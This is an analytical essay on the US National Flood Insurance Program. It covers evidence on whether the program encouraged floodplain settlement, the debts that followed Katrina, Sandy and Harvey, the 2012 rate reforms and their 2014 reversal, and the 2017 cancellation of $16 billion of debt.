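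They found that joining raised a county's population by about 5%. Populations had not been diverging before the maps came, which suggests that the maps weren't simply following growth. The effect grew by about 3.6 percentage points with each additional flood a year, and there was no significant effect in places with no history of flooding. This link to flood risk makes their result easier to believe than the one for inland permits in Florida, where most of the increase did not depend on flood risk.

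Most of the extra people in flood-prone counties were existing residents who would otherwise have moved away, not the new beachfront buyers people commonly imagine. The number of residents who stayed rose by 5.6%. The number of newcomers rose by an estimated 3%, but this figure is imprecise and could be zero.

The 5% figure is surprisingly large. About 6% of a county's residents leave in a normal year, so the program would have to cut departures by about a sixth every year to add 5% to the population in five years just by keeping people. But many residents of a flood-prone county live outside the floodplain, and only about half of the single-family homes in high-risk zones had flood insurance in 2006. The estimate also shrank when the researchers allowed each county its own long-term growth trend, although they argue this adjustment removes part of the real effect.

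Disaster aid may account for some of it, since a community that refused to join would also have lost access to aid. Peralta and Scott think aid mattered little, because household grants were capped at $33,000 while a flood policy could pay up to $250,000. That comparison probably understates the role of aid. A household pays nothing in advance for a grant, and Landry and colleagues found that owners near the Gulf Coast who expected a grant were less likely to buy insurance.

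Peralta and Scott also estimate that the program exposed 6.6% more people to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans and 14% more to Hurricane Harvey in Houston. They extrapolated these figures from the average response of counties with similar flood histories and didn't measure the effect in either city. The estimates compare the program with no flood insurance at all, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the effect came from low prices. The figures therefore don't show how many people would have left if the program had charged full price.

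### What the building rules did

The program's rules discouraged building in floodplains. Ostriker and Russo (2022), in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, measured the rules' effect by digitising some of Florida's first flood maps, drawn in the 1970s and 1980s, for parts of eleven counties. Surveyors' data were crude then, so the line between the high-risk zone and the land outside it was often arbitrary. Before the maps existed, land just inside the line was used in much the same way as land just outside, so any difference today is probably due to the rules.

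They found 9% less development just inside the line than just outside it. House prices were, if anything, slightly higher inside, which suggests that the rules raised building costs and developers passed some of the increase on to buyers. After the rules took effect, the share of new houses that were elevated rose by 27 percentage points.

A comparison across a boundary can exaggerate the fall in building. If the rules push ten houses from one side of the line to the other, the gap between the two sides grows by twenty. Ostriker and Russo accounted for this with a model of where people want to live and what it costs to build there. In their model, expected flood damage in Florida is 60% lower with the rules than without them. About a quarter of the reduction came from building in safer places, and the rest from raising the houses that developers still built in the zone. In a 2023 summary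 of the research, they put the fall in new floodplain development at almost a fifth over 40 years.

The 60% figure depends on the assumption that developers would not have raised houses unless the law required it. The researchers found some evidence for this, since buyers would not pay more for an elevated house. But the rules also required costly elevation in places with modest risk and still allowed too much building in the most dangerous ones. The researchers estimate that the rules achieved at most about a tenth of the possible benefit to society. A charge that matched each house's flood risk would have produced a much larger gain, more than $2,700 per new house. Gilbert White's task force recommended a charge of this kind in 1966.

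These findings are compatible with Peralta and Scott's. Owners on both sides of Ostriker and Russo's line could buy federal flood insurance, so the comparison measures the effect of the rules and higher premiums inside the zone, not the effect of having the program at all. Insurance could have kept more people in a flood-prone county while the rules shifted some new construction there to higher ground.

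The rules also depended on maps that owners could challenge. *The Shape of Regulation* (Ostriker and Russo, 2025) followed Florida's flood zones from about 1980 to 2017. About 80% of the land kept the same status, but the zones became more ragged, with more holes and notches. This happened most in heavily developed areas, where more people stood to gain from escaping the rules, and the changes did not match differences in flood risk. In Miami-Dade County, the paper found no sign that owners in areas with more ragged zones had raised their land to earn an exemption. The pattern is a correlation, and some of the redrawing may have corrected real mistakes, but it suggests that the rules weakened where they affected the most people.

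Local governments can choose to be stricter. In New Jersey, more than three-quarters of towns have reduced floodplain development since the turn of the century and about a quarter have ended it, according to research described in Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024). They did this through ordinary zoning changes and by refusing permits. Federal flood insurance was available throughout, so it doesn't make floodplain building inevitable.

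### Rebuilding in the same place

Collier, Keys and Mulder (2026), in *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer*, point to the most extreme repetitive loss properties, which owners continually rebuild. The program clearly paid for this rebuilding, but it is harder to tell whether the program caused it.

An owner without flood insurance might also rebuild with savings, a federal grant or a cheap disaster loan. The owner might instead sell the damaged house at a low price to someone who repairs it and moves in. To measure the program's effect, researchers would need to follow similar flooded houses with and without insurance and compare how many people still lived in them ten years later. Peralta and Scott's finding that the program mainly kept existing residents in place fits the idea that insurance encouraged rebuilding, but they counted everyone in a county, most of whom had not just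 been flooded.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors, estimated in 2016 that subsidised homeowners' insurance, which doesn't cover floods, had led to too much rebuilding of flood-prone property in Florida. Their work makes it more plausible that subsidised flood insurance had the same effect, but doesn't show how large that effect was.

The program's rules made repairing a damaged house where it stood the easiest choice. Unless the damage was substantial, an owner could restore the house at its old height and keep the subsidised rate. An owner who tore it down and built a new one lost the discount and had to meet the elevation standard.

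### Protecting existing homes

The subsidised rate also removed most of the incentive to raise an old house, roughly four-fifths of it judging by average premiums in 1994. An owner paying full price could have cut the annual premium from about $1,100 to $247 by raising the house to modern standards, saving $853. An owner with the discount paid only $401 and would have saved $154. Over 30 years, the savings would have been about $25,600 and $4,600, before interest. These averages cover different houses in different places, so any one owner's saving could have been quite different.

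Cheap flood insurance encourages building in floodplains only if owners respond to the low price. Hudson and colleagues (2017) compared the precautions of insured and uninsured households in Germany and the United States and found little evidence of the moral hazard that economists expect, in which insured people are more careless.

One explanation is that many people don't reason about floods the way moral hazard requires. They don't decide that the furnace can stay in the basement because the insurer will now pay for the damage. People who worry about floods are more likely both to buy a policy and to move the furnace upstairs. Even a fully insured owner has reasons to keep the water out, since a flooded home is miserable to live in and full of things that no insurer can replace. A company that employs people to calculate its risks may behave differently.

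But the same explanation makes the comparison less informative. Suppose worried owners buy insurance and take three precautions, but would take four without it, while unworried owners never insure and take two. Insured households would take more precautions than uninsured ones, even though insurance had made every insured household less careful. So Hudson and colleagues' result is good evidence that insured households are not a reckless group, but weaker evidence that insurance has no effect on how careful they are.

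Other research suggests that many owners pay little attention to the price of flood insurance. Wagner (2022) found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk flood zones bought it, even though premiums were only two-thirds of the cost of covering them. So many owners turned down the discounted insurance that it's hard to believe the discount was a major reason for choosing a house. Wagner also found that owners' decisions to insure were related to visible differences in how well their houses were adapted to flooding, not to private knowledge of their risk.

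Some owners respond to prices, however. Collier and colleagues, drawing on work by Wagner, Mulder, and Ostriker and Russo, conclude that owners invest more in protection where the program's premiums reflect risk. For existing homes, this is a better argument against low premiums than the fear that insured people become careless. An owner who would raise a house to save $853 a year may not do it to save $154, and may never learn that the house is dangerous.

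Buyers' ignorance of flood risk may matter as much as the low price of insurance. Lee (2024) studied laws that require sellers to tell buyers about flood risk. The laws reduced the number of people living in high-risk areas and cut the probability of flood damage by 31%. Premiums didn't change, so some people must have been living in dangerous places because nobody had told them about the risk. A low premium makes this ignorance worse, because a buyer who sees a $401 bill will reasonably assume that the risk is small.

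### How strong a claim the evidence supports

Several other forces also encouraged building in floodplains. People like living near water and will pay a lot for it. A levee makes the land behind it look safe and can attract new houses, which then flood if the levee fails. Towns collect property taxes from new floodplain houses, while the federal government pays much of the bill when they flood, so local officials have a reason to approve them whatever the insurance costs. The best studies account for some of these influences by comparing places that joined the program at different times, or land on either side of a boundary. But they can't separate the effect of cheap insurance from the effects of other things that came with membership, such as continued access to disaster aid.

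Research suggests that the program did not encourage the building of new houses inside the mapped flood zones. Building on the Florida coast did not rise when communities joined, and the program's elevation rules moved some construction out of the zones and led builders to elevate much of the rest. Collier and colleagues say that the program's failure to price risk led to more construction in high-risk areas. They may be right about towns in the emergency phase, where new houses could get discounted insurance before the elevation rules took effect, and about land just outside the mapped zones, where the program mostly ignored differences in risk.

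The best-supported claim is that federal flood insurance made the population of flood-prone counties larger than it would have been with no flood insurance, probably by a few percent and mostly by helping existing residents stay. The discount for old buildings also gave their owners much less reason to elevate them. Nobody has shown how much of the population increase was due to low premiums and how much would have happened even if every owner had paid full price.

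## Hurricane Katrina, the 2012 rate increases and their reversal in 2014

The flood program had no debt at the end of fiscal 2004. Two years later it owed the Treasury about $17 billion, and it has been in debt ever since.

### One hurricane season

FEMA began borrowing shortly before Hurricane Katrina. Four hurricanes in 2004 produced an estimated $1.8 billion of claims, and by August 2005 the agency had borrowed $300 million to help pay them, according to GAO's *Federal Emergency Management Agency*. Katrina struck the Gulf Coast at the end of that month, and Rita and Wilma followed in the autumn. The Congressional Budget Office found that the three storms cost the program more than all its previous years combined. Katrina's claims alone exceeded the earlier total by more than $1 billion, according to FEMA testimony reported in Claims Journal's *GAO* (2008).

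The program borrowed $16.6 billion in fiscal 2006, about eight times its annual premium revenue. Its legal borrowing limit was $1.5 billion when Katrina hit. Congress raised the limit to $3.5 billion soon after the storm, to $18.5 billion in November 2005 and to $20.775 billion in March 2006.

Congress had little choice but to provide the money, because policyholders had paid their premiums and had valid claims. Refusing would have meant defaulting on flooded families in New Orleans. The borrowing authority therefore didn't work as a limit. Congress increased it almost fourteenfold in under seven months, with no realistic plan for repayment.

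Donald Marron, then the acting director of CBO, told senators that the program was highly unlikely to repay such a large debt out of its premiums and fees (Marron 2006, *The Budgetary Treatment of Subsidies in the National Flood Insurance Program*). In March 2006 GAO added the program to its list of high-risk federal activities. By 2008 the Senate had passed a bill that would have forgiven the debt, but the House passed a very different one and neither became law.

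The program barely reduced its debt over the next few years. By late 2009 it had paid the Treasury $2.9 billion in interest and principal since the 2005 storms, and it still owed $19 billion. It repaid $1.25 billion over the following two years. Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New Jersey and New York in October 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress raised the program's borrowing limit to $30.425 billion in January 2013, and the program borrowed another $6.25 billion that fiscal year, which brought the debt to $24 billion.

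### Three explanations of the debt

Critics blame the program's debt on its low prices. Its defenders can reply that 2005 was a freak year, or that Congress always meant the program to borrow in extreme years rather than save for them. All three explanations could be partly right.

The imaginary program described earlier loses $1 billion in an ordinary year and $20 billion in a catastrophic one, with a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe each year. Ignoring running costs, it needs to collect $1.38 billion a year. In this example, the catastrophe comes in year 28, just as Katrina came in the 28th year of the National Flood Insurance Program's loss records, which begin in 1978.

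| What the program does | Savings when the catastrophe comes | What it must borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Charges $1 billion a year | None | $19 billion |
| Charges $1.38 billion, but gives away each year's surplus | None | $18.6 billion |
| Charges $1.38 billion and saves each year's surplus | $10.3 billion | $8.4 billion |

Even a program that charged enough and saved its entire surplus would have to borrow $8.4 billion, because the catastrophe happened to come early. The other $10.6 billion of borrowing comes from low prices and a failure to save, and fixing only one of these would barely reduce it. Higher prices hardly help if the program gives the surplus away, and a program that charges $1 billion never has a surplus to save.

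Prices matter even more after the catastrophe. A program that charges $1.38 billion a year in premiums can pay off its $8.4 billion debt in 22 ordinary years, ignoring interest, but at $1 billion a year it can never pay off any of the debt because the costs of an ordinary year use up all the premiums.

To find out how much each explanation contributed to the real debt, we would want to know how premiums compared with expected losses, how rare a year like 2005 is, and what the program did with its surpluses in good years.

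The official discounts left the program short. Marron estimated that it was collecting about 60% of the premiums it needed, a gap of $1.3 billion a year. The average subsidised policy cost $710, while the full-risk premium was $1,775. FEMA put the gap at $750 million, according to a second GAO statement titled *Federal Emergency Management Agency*, from January 2006. Much of the difference probably comes from payments to the private insurers that sell the policies. Marron's estimate, made for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), assumed that those payments would rise in proportion to premiums. CBO later noted that if the payments stayed flat, subsidised owners were already paying 55 to 60% of the full price, rather than 35 to 40%.

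In December 2014 GAO estimated that the discounts had cost the program $16 billion to $25 billion in premiums between 2002 and 2013, or $11 billion to $17 billion after expenses. The debt rose from $10 million to $24 billion over roughly the same period, so the lost premiums after expenses equal roughly half to 70% of it. These figures are rough because FEMA didn't know the elevation of most of the houses with discounted premiums, so GAO relied on FEMA's general statements about the size of the discount, which went back to a 1999 study. GAO also assumed that no one would have dropped their insurance at the higher price.

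The discounts alone can't explain the losses, though. CBO's 2009 figures imply that policies at official full-risk rates brought in $2.4 billion in 2005 and 2006 and cost $13.5 billion. The program lost about $17 billion in 2005, so well over half of that loss seems to have come from policies that were officially priced at full risk. The exact split is uncertain, however, because in an early, partial count, subsidised properties accounted for 61% of the Katrina claims filed by November 2005.

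CBO could not tell whether the full-risk rates were also too low. It expected losses on the scale of 2005 to recur much less often than once in 29 years, so even a correctly priced program could have had the same record. A program that charged too little could also show a surplus in most years. Telling the two apart from claims alone would take many decades of data, or centuries if flood risk is changing. FEMA's methods didn't answer the question either, because it added a safety margin of 10% in most high-risk zones and 20% in coastal zones exposed to large waves, but used old maps that missed coastal erosion.

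Bad luck is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Even if a year like 2005 has only a 1% chance of happening in any given year, the chance of at least one in 28 years is about 25%. The program had not been unlucky before then either, since Marron pointed out that it had never suffered a truly catastrophic loss until 2005. GAO had warned in 1994 that a catastrophe could exceed the program's borrowing authority, and CBO pointed out that a strong enough storm hitting Miami or Houston could cost even more than the 2005 season.

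The best evidence on prices came in 2017, when CBO estimated losses on about 5 million policies in effect in August 2016. It used commercial catastrophe models, which don't depend only on the program's own short history. According to Carrier Management (2017), an insurance trade publication, CBO expected claims of $3.7 billion a year, $1.1 billion more than FEMA had projected from historical data. The program's yearly shortfall was $1.4 billion, and the other $300 million arose because surcharges on policies didn't cover the cost of the discounts. By then, underestimated risk was a bigger problem than the official discounts. The same may have been true in 2005, when FEMA was already relying on old flood data.

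According to the Congressional Research Service, the program was designed to borrow for truly extreme events, not to save for them. FEMA put its safety margins into the same pool of money it used for claims and expenses, rather than into a separate reserve. The program probably couldn't buy reinsurance for catastrophes either, according to GAO's *Continued Actions Needed to Address Financial and Operational Issues*.

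Borrowing for rare disasters is a reasonable policy, and Marron thought the program would need a backup source of money even with correct prices. But borrowing works only if the program earns a surplus in ordinary years to repay the debt. Over the 20 years to fiscal 2005, the program roughly broke even, paying out about $300 million more than it took in. Its design meant it had to borrow heavily in 2005, and its prices were too low for it to pay the money back.

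The federal budget made this hard to see. It recorded cash going in and out, so the program showed a surplus in 11 of those 20 years. The budget includes an estimate of the long-run subsidy for federal loans, but it had no such estimate for flood insurance.

### The Biggert-Waters Act

Congress tried to correct the flood program's prices in July 2012 with the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act, which it passed as part of a large transport bill. The Act was named after Judy Biggert, an Illinois Republican, and Maxine Waters, a California Democrat.

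Under the Act, owners of second homes and businesses would pay 25% more each year until they reached the full-risk rate. The same increases would apply to "severe" repetitive loss properties, such as a house with four claims of more than $5,000 each, and to buildings that had been badly damaged or extensively renovated. These groups held about 41% of the 1.1 million subsidised policies by GAO's count, though this may be slightly too high because FEMA couldn't distinguish businesses from churches and schools.

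Most people who lived in an older house kept the discount, but anyone who bought such a house after July 6, 2012 had to pay the full-risk rate immediately. So did owners of buildings that had no flood insurance on that date and owners who deliberately let their policies lapse. Owners who refused help with reducing their flood risk after a major disaster could also lose the discount.

The Act also required FEMA to phase out grandfathered rates over five years, according to E&E News' *FEMA doesn’t know if wealthy homeowners receive flood subsidies*. This threatened to raise premiums for owners who had followed all the rules when they built.

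For the first time, the program had to build a reserve fund, with a target of 1% of the total value it insured. That was roughly $12 billion, less than it had borrowed after Katrina. FEMA was unlikely to meet even the early yearly targets, partly because the law capped premium increases, according to the GAO findings quoted in United Policyholders' *GAO Issues Dire Report on National Flood Insurance Program*.

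Higher rates might not have brought in more money. Using a study of demand from 1984 to 1993, Marron had calculated that if premiums on subsidised policies rose by 150%, enough to end the discount, about 10% of the affected owners would drop out and many others would buy much less cover. Total cover would fall by about 60%, and premium income would stay about the same. A 1999 study by PricewaterhouseCoopers had estimated that as many as half of the affected owners might leave. On either estimate, the reform would have done little to repay the existing debt. Its main financial benefit would have been smaller losses in the next disaster, since the remaining owners would be paying for their own risk.

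### What owners faced

At 2005 prices, the average subsidised premium of $710 would have risen to $1,775. The owner of a second home would have paid about $888 after the first increase and $1,109 after the second, and reached the full rate at the fifth increase. Someone buying an ordinary home would have paid the full $1,775 in the first year.

Some increases were far larger. For the lowest-lying houses, the full-risk rate could be ten times the subsidised one, which would turn a $710 bill into $7,100. In January 2014 news reports described tenfold increases under the new law. But the 1999 study had found that 44% of the buildings old enough for the discount would cost less to insure at full-risk rates, because they stood on fairly high ground. To find out which group they were in, owners often had to pay a surveyor for an elevation certificate, which typically cost $500 to $2,000 or more.

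The owners had a good case. The government had offered the discount since 1968 and had always let it pass to the next buyer. Federal rules required lenders to make many of these owners buy the insurance, and the government set the price. A family that checked the premium before buying a house had taken reasonable care.

FEMA's delay in applying the law made the increases harder on recent buyers. The rule about sales covered homes bought after July 6, 2012, but FEMA didn't start applying it until October 1, 2013. A family could buy a house in September 2012, budget for the discounted premium, and learn a year later that Congress had abolished the discount before they bought.

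A higher premium also lowers the price of a house, because buyers take the yearly bill into account. At a 5% interest rate, an extra $1,065 a year forever costs as much as a one-time loss of about $21,000. For an increase from $710 to $7,100 a year, the equivalent loss is about $128,000, which could be most of a family's savings. The loss often falls on someone who didn't gain from the discount. If an earlier owner sold the house at a price that reflected cheap insurance, that owner kept the gain and the buyer paid for the discount in the purchase price. The economist Gordon Tullock used the term "transitional gains trap" for this situation, in which ending a subsidy already built into an asset's price hurts people who never received a windfall.

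This is a strong argument for warning owners, phasing in the increases and helping those who can't pay. It doesn't mean that owners were entitled to the discount forever, because the flood risk was real and other people had been paying for it.

The 2012 Act required FEMA to study whether owners could afford the new premiums, but the higher rates took effect before the study was finished. GAO found that FEMA couldn't identify all the properties that received discounts, and the National Academy of Sciences was not due to deliver its affordability reports until 2015. Congress therefore raised the rates and then cut them without knowing how many people were in serious difficulty.

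CBO's later figures suggest that premiums were not a heavy burden for the typical policyholder. In 2016 the median home premium was $520, and in the median neighbourhood premiums came to 0.8% of household income. But these figures describe premiums after Congress had reversed the steepest increases, and medians don't show the burden on an owner whose bill had gone up tenfold.

Insurers also applied the new rates inconsistently. FEMA sent more than 350 pages of instructions to its contractor and to the software companies that served insurers. The contractor had made only half the required changes by the October 2013 deadline and had switched off some automatic error checks. GAO found that 49% of the new policies that should have carried full-risk rates over the next five months, more than 50,000, still got the discount. FEMA traced most of these errors to one company's software. Two neighbours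 who bought similar houses in the same month could get very different bills because their insurers used different software.

### The campaign and the 2014 Act

The strongest opposition came from places that Katrina and Sandy had flooded. Greater New Orleans, Inc., a regional business group, led a national coalition against the increases, and George Kasimos, a homeowner in Toms River, New Jersey, founded Stop FEMA Now. Owners, including some who feared that a new map would put them in a flood zone for the first time, called their representatives.

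Maxine Waters, whose name was on the 2012 Act, became a leading advocate of undoing much of it. A Senate bill from Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, and Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican, would have delayed many of the increases for about four years while FEMA worked on affordability. The White House first opposed the bill and then supported it. The Senate passed it by 67 to 32 in January 2014.

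The House preferred to repeal some of the increases outright. Michael Grimm, a Republican whose New York district Sandy had flooded, sponsored its bill. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, said that some people had to choose between spending their life savings on flood insurance and walking away from their homes. Budget hawks, insurers, scientists and environmentalists formed an unusual alliance against the bill. Jeb Hensarling, the Texas Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for the program, warned that it would postpone sound rates for perhaps a generation.

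The House passed the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act 306 to 91 on March 4, 2014, with 86 Republicans and five Democrats voting against it. The Senate passed it 72 to 22 nine days later, and President Barack Obama signed it on March 21.

The new law reversed the increases that hit home buyers all at once, but kept most of the gradual ones:

| Property or policy | Under the 2012 Act | Under the 2014 Act |
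|---|---|---|
| Older home bought after July 6, 2012 | Full-risk rate at once | Discount restored |
| Older building uninsured on July 6, 2012 | Full-risk rate at once | Discount restored |
| Policy that the owner deliberately let lapse | Full-risk rate at once | Same, unless the owner no longer had to hold insurance |
| Other older main homes with a discount | Increases of up to 20% a year, with no minimum | Generally 5 to 15% a year |
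| Second homes, businesses and severe repetitive loss properties | 25% more each year | 25% more each year |
| Grandfathered rates | Phased out | Kept |

FEMA refunded the difference to owners who had paid more than the restored discounted rates. It began sending refunds in October 2014 and had issued almost all of them by December, Carrier Management (2015) reported. The reserve fund remained in place, and FEMA now had to tell owners their property's full flood risk, even if they paid a discounted rate.

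With slower premium increases, the main homes that got their discounts back could keep them much longer. A premium that has to rise to two and a half times its starting level needs five increases of 25%, but 19 increases of 5%. GAO calculated that some owners could keep part of their discount for more than 30 years at the slowest rate of increase, so Hensarling's "generation" was a fair description of the worst cases. GAO also warned that the number of discounted policies could grow, because uninsured older buildings could once again join at the subsidised rate.

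To pay for the reversal, Congress added a yearly surcharge of $25 to policies on main homes and $250 to most others. Official forecasters expected the Act to have almost no effect on the program's net income over the next ten years. But it replaced some risk-based premiums with a flat charge, so policyholders at lower risk helped pay for those at higher risk.

### Why the increases didn't last

By Marron's figures, each policyholder with the discount had far more at stake than each taxpayer who funded it. Ending the discount would have cost about 1.2 million policyholders an average of $1,065 a year each. Spread across roughly 115 million American households, the same $1.3 billion comes to about $11 each. An owner facing a $1,065 increase will phone a member of Congress and perhaps vote differently. Few taxpayers will do either over $11, and most didn't know they were paying it.

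The costs also came sooner than the benefits. Owners got their bills in the autumn of 2013 and could immediately see how much value their houses might lose. Taxpayers would benefit mainly after a later hurricane, when the program would owe less than it otherwise would have. No one could identify that saving in advance, and few would have noticed it afterwards.

The losers also lived close together. CBO's 2017 study found that 33 counties, mostly on the southeast coast and the Gulf of Mexico, produced nearly 90% of the shortfall across all the counties where the program lost money. Those 33 counties held 41% of all policies, and their policyholders paid on average $840 a year too little. The program ran a surplus in 2,161 of the 2,984 counties that CBO examined, so policyholders in most counties were, on average, paying too much. Candice Miller, a Republican who wanted Michigan to leave the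 program, was one of the few members of Congress who made an issue of this. The figures are for 2016, and counties aren't congressional districts, but if members had voted in the interest of most of their insured constituents, the bill would have struggled to get 306 votes.

Concentrated losses don't fully explain the reversal, because Congress kept the 25% increases for owners of second homes and businesses, who also lost money immediately and could organise. Unlike the home buyers, these owners saw their bills rise over several years. They also got less sympathy, since no one loses their only home when the insurance on a beach house goes up. Gradual increases alone don't seem to have been enough to win support. The Senate voted 65 to 34 against an amendment by Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, that would have let premiums rise by up to 25% a year instead of delaying the increases.

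Congress could instead have kept the higher rates and helped the people who couldn't pay them. The economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues proposed vouchers for needy owners who agreed to make their houses safer. Premiums would still have reflected each house's risk, and Congress would have had to fund the help openly. But officials needed to know which owners had low incomes and what their full-risk premiums would be, and in 2014 FEMA had neither. GAO still recommends replacing limits on how fast premiums can rise with aid based on income. In December 2025, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to provide such aid, according to EESI, an environmental policy group.

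## The cancelled debt of 2017 and what the program owes now

The flood program repaid $1 billion of its debt in fiscal 2014, the year Congress reversed the rate increases, and has repaid no principal since. In January 2017 it borrowed another $1.6 billion, partly to make payments on what it already owed, according to the Congressional Research Service. That brought the debt to $24.6 billion months before the hurricane season began.

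### The autumn of 2017

Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in late August, and Irma and Maria followed in September. On September 22, FEMA borrowed $5.825 billion and reached its legal borrowing limit of $30.425 billion. Insurance Journal reported that the agency expected to run out of money for claims as early as the week of October 23.

On October 4 the White House asked Congress to cancel $16 billion of the debt. In its *Letter regarding additional funding and reforms*, the Office of Management and Budget blamed "unforeseen, unanticipated events", but CBO had warned years earlier about a storm hitting Houston.

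The administration also proposed that the program stop insuring newly built homes and commercial customers after 2021 and drop homes that storms hit repeatedly, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Seeks $29B in Hurricane Disaster Relief Funds* (2017). The Office of Management and Budget's *NFIP Reform Proposals* included help for policyholders earning less than 80% of their area's median income.

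Congress attached none of these reforms to the disaster relief bill that President Donald Trump signed on October 26. Section 308 of the bill cancelled the $16 billion. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the section also labelled the cancellation an emergency requirement, which exempts a measure from the usual budget limits. On November 9, FEMA borrowed $6.1 billion to pay claims from the three hurricanes.

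Congress could have paid the same claims by raising the borrowing limit again, as it had after Katrina and Sandy, instead of cancelling debt. An increase of $6.1 billion would have left the program owing about $36.5 billion. Cancellation moved $16 billion of old losses from future policyholders to taxpayers. It also freed more borrowing authority than the program needed that autumn, leaving $9.9 billion unused after the November loan.

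### What the program owes

The federal fiscal year starts in October, so the cancellation falls in fiscal 2018. All figures are in billions of dollars, and the legal limit was $30.425 billion throughout.

| Fiscal year | Borrowed | Repaid or cancelled | Debt at year end | Authority left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6.25 | – | 24.0 | 6.425 |
| 2014 | – | 1.0 repaid | 23.0 | 7.425 |
| 2015–2016 | – | – | 23.0 | 7.425 |
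| 2017 | 7.425 | – | 30.425 | 0 |
| 2018 | 6.1 | 16.0 cancelled | 20.525 | 9.9 |
| 2019–2024 | – | – | 20.525 | 9.9 |
| 2025 | 2.0 | – | 22.525 | 7.9 |
| 2026 (to March) | – | – | 22.525 | 7.9 |

The program went more than seven years without a new loan. Then Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck two weeks apart in the autumn of 2024, with projected claims of more than $10 billion. On February 10, 2025, FEMA borrowed $2 billion. FEMA (2025) explained that premiums usually cover claims in years without a catastrophic flood, but that the program can't pay for several catastrophes in one year without outside money.

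Since 2005 the program has borrowed about $41 billion, repaid $2.82 billion of principal and paid $6.17 billion of interest. Interest now costs about $619 million a year, which is more than an eighth of the $4.6 billion in yearly revenue given in the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). The yearly interest comes to about $136 for each of the program's 4.55 million policies.

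Those payments don't reduce the debt. To clear it in 30 years at the same interest rate, about 2.75%, the program would have to pay $1.1 billion a year, or roughly $245 per policy, without borrowing again. That isn't realistic, because it has needed large loans after Katrina, Sandy, Harvey and Helene, all within 20 years.

The program also has little money for the next catastrophe. In September 2025 it held $1.7 billion in cash, of which $1.1 billion was in the reserve fund that Congress created in 2012. The fund's legal target would now be about $13 billion. With its remaining borrowing authority, the program could raise about $9.6 billion on top of incoming premiums. Harvey's claims alone exceeded $9 billion, and after a season like 2005, FEMA would have to ask Congress for help again.

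### Whose budget is soft?

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms that lost money year after year in socialist economies but never closed. He said they had a "soft budget constraint." Managers who expect the government to cover their losses have less reason to avoid them.

The flood program has had reason to expect Congress to rescue it. Congress appropriated money to repay the program's loans in the early 1980s, raised its borrowing limit after Katrina and again after Sandy, and in 2017 cancelled most of the debt the program had owed before that year's hurricanes.

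But Kornai's managers could act to reduce their losses, and FEMA has much less freedom to do so. Congress limits yearly premium increases to 18% for main homes and 25% for other policies, and FEMA can't turn away a house because it is likely to flood. FEMA bears some blame, since the grandfathered rate was its own policy. Still, it bought more reinsurance in 2018, the year after the debt cancellation, than it had in 2017, and in 2021 it introduced a pricing system that raised many premiums. If the prospect of rescue had been making the agency careless, we would expect it to have taken less care after the cancellation.

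The idea fits Congress better, because Congress both restricts premiums and decides on the rescue. It can keep owners' bills low now and cover the loss later, in an emergency bill that is hard to vote against. The 2014 reversal is consistent with this, since Congress cut premiums while the program owed more than $20 billion. But it is weak evidence, because owners were so angry about their bills that Congress might have cut premiums even if the program had owed nothing.

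The flood program therefore needs a different remedy. A socialist government could have hardened the constraint by letting a few firms fail, but refusing to help in October 2017, as after Katrina, would have hurt flooded families, who had no control over the premiums. A rule that binds Congress is more likely to work. HUD proposed such a rule in 1966, under which Congress would have paid for the discounts directly.

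### The arguments over cancellation

Only current and future policyholders are responsible for repaying the debt. It is unfair that someone who bought a first home in 2020 and pays a full-risk premium also pays interest on debt from Katrina, which other people's low premiums helped create. Private insurers, which had about 643,000 flood policies in May 2026, have no such debt. If a quarter of the program's policyholders left, the interest would rise from $136 to $181 for each one who stayed, giving more of them a reason to leave.

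Supporters of cancellation can also appeal to the program's original design. The Cato Institute quotes a National Research Council report, which found that under the 1968 Act the Treasury was meant to act as a reinsurer and pay for catastrophic losses. On that reading, taxpayers were supposed to bear part of the cost of a storm like Katrina, and the Treasury shifted that cost to policyholders by lending the money. But the Act also provided for loans, which the program had to repay with interest. In 2017 Maxine Waters introduced a bill to forgive the program's debt, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *H.R. 3936, Bill Introduced*.

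Opponents thought Congress was giving up its best chance of reform. Heritage Action (2017), a conservative lobbying group, called the plan a bailout. SmarterSafer (2017), a coalition that included taxpayer advocates, environmental groups and insurance interests, wanted Congress to make sure flooded owners got their money quickly. But it opposed forgiving the debt without comprehensive reform because this would hide how much the program really owed, according to Intelligent Insurer's *US flood programme NFIP's $16bn support no alternative to comprehensive reform*.

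The floodplain managers' association, ASFPM, supported debt relief but strongly objected to attaching 15 reform ideas to it. The association wanted to settle the reforms in the full reauthorisation of the program, which Congress was already working on and which was due by December 8. The House Financial Services Committee's *21st Century Flood Reform Act* (2017) had gone to the full House in September.

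SmarterSafer's worry has held up better than ASFPM's plan. Congress never passed the full reauthorisation, and once FEMA could pay its claims, no deadline forced Congress to deal with prices. CBO had just estimated a yearly shortfall of $1.4 billion, and at that rate the program could expect to lose another $16 billion in a little over 11 years.

In ASFPM's favour, the money was due to run out less than three weeks after the White House's request, and a bill containing 15 disputed reforms might well have failed. As a third choice, Congress could have raised the borrowing limit to let FEMA pay the claims, and cancelled old debt only as premiums reached full-risk levels. This would have relieved policyholders of past losses without making it easier to run up new ones.

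### Compared with disaster aid

Taxpayers would have paid for floods even if the program had never existed. Federal relief grew from 6.2% of total damage after Hurricane Diane in 1955 to 48.3% after Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972, according to Peter Van Doren of the Cato Institute. He concludes that flood insurance, despite its flaws, is better than a return to such aid, and that Congress should focus on charging the right price.

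The same CBO estimates put expected claims at $3.7 billion a year, so the shortfall would leave taxpayers paying about 38 cents of every dollar of claims if the program never repaid its loans. If there had been no program and Congress had paid the same owners a share of their losses as aid, the Agnes rate would have cost about $1.8 billion a year, more than the program's shortfall. The Diane rate would have cost only $230 million. By this rough comparison, the program cost taxpayers less only if aid would have covered more than 38% of the damage.

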